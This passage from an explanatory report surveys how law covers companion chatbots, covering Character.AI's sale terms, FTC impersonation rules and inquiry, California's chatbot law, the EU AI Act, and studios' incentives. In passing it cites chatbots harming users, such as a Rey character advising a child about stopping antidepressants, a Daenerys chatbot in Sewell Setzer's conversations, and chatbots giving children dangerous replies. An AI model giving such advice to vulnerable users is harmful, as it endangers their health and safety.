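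The company's draft sale contract included none of the nine conditions the states had proposed to protect users' data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The judge had already indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the auction rules (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*), but that did not settle whether he would approve the sale or add conditions to it. The Character.AI Team promises in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no accounts or data of users under 18 will pass to the buyer. This protects those children's past conversations, but it doesn't prevent a child from opening a new account with a false age.

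### Rules on impersonation, disclosure and safety

A US Federal Trade Commission rule, in force since April 2024, prohibits anyone from falsely posing as a business or government agency in commerce, or falsely claiming to be connected with one. It lets the FTC seek refunds and civil penalties. The fake bank chatbot would clearly break the rule. An app that pretended to come from Disney might too, but a chatbot does not pose as a business merely by speaking as Rey.

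In February 2024, the FTC proposed to extend the rule to impersonation of individuals, which would help people like the woman who sold her home for someone impersonating Steve Burton. It also proposed to cover companies that supply tools they know, or have reason to know, will be used for impersonation. It had adopted neither change by the end of 2025. The FTC can still act in some of these cases under its general power against deceptive business practices.

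In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they run companion chatbots. It asked how they develop and approve characters, test for harm to children and enforce age limits. The orders were part of a study rather than a prosecution, and the FTC had published no findings by early 2026. The study could still produce evidence that outside testers lack, such as companies' own records of how often their chatbots give children dangerous replies.

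California's law on companion chatbots has been in force since 1 January 2026. An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must repeat the AI notice at least every three hours, suggest a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

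That right to sue matters because users have no claim under trademark or copyright law. But the duties address some dangers better than others. A crisis procedure might have interrupted Sewell Setzer's conversations with Daenerys if the software had recognised what he meant. It might not have applied to Emma, who was talking about stopping antidepressants, not suicide. A reminder after three hours would have come too late to affect Rey's advice to her. Another California law, also in force since January 2026, prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. It could apply to a chatbot that claims to be a doctor, but probably not to one that claims to be a fictional character such as Rey.

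The European Union's AI Act has required companies since 2 August 2026 to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Businesses that publish deepfakes must also say that the material is artificial. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or, for a large company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm.

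| Measure | Status | Would it have covered Rey's advice to a real child? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kentucky's lawsuit | Pending | Possibly, if the company misled families about safety |
| FTC impersonation rule | In force for businesses and government agencies | No |
| FTC inquiry | Study begun in September 2025 | Not directly, but it could lead to enforcement |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force | Probably not |
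| EU disclosure duty | In force | No, only the failure to say it was an AI |

Disclosure is the easiest of these duties to check and to obey, but in the experiment with cloned voices, trust did not detectably fall when people learned that their partner was an AI.

### When an owner's interests differ from users'

An owner has no duty to act when a chatbot of its character harms someone. Warner Bros. Discovery's rights in *Game of Thrones* did not stop Sewell from using Character.AI for ten months, and the company may not have known that the Daenerys chatbot existed. A studio might also tolerate unofficial chatbots because they keep fans interested in a series, or because suing teenagers would look bad. An owner that objects can have the chatbot removed without checking whether it gave dangerous answers.

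Owners can also have harmless chatbots removed. The publisher of *Call of Duty* could object even to the chatbot in which soldiers opened a bakery, and Disney's letter made no exception for a Moana chatbot that only told sea stories.

Removing one company's characters may not make children safer. Suppose a child has 200 conversations a year on a site where one in 100 goes badly wrong, whichever character she talks to. She can expect two bad conversations a year. If a studio has its characters removed and she switches to unfamiliar characters that run on the same model, she can still expect two. The removal helps her only if she talks less, she trusts the new characters less, or the model behaves better when it plays them.

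A licence can make a product look safer without reducing the risk, as happened with Kristen Bell's voice on Meta's services. Trademark law makes it risky for a developer to use an official logo without permission, but it doesn't generally require a studio to test the chatbot's answers before giving permission.
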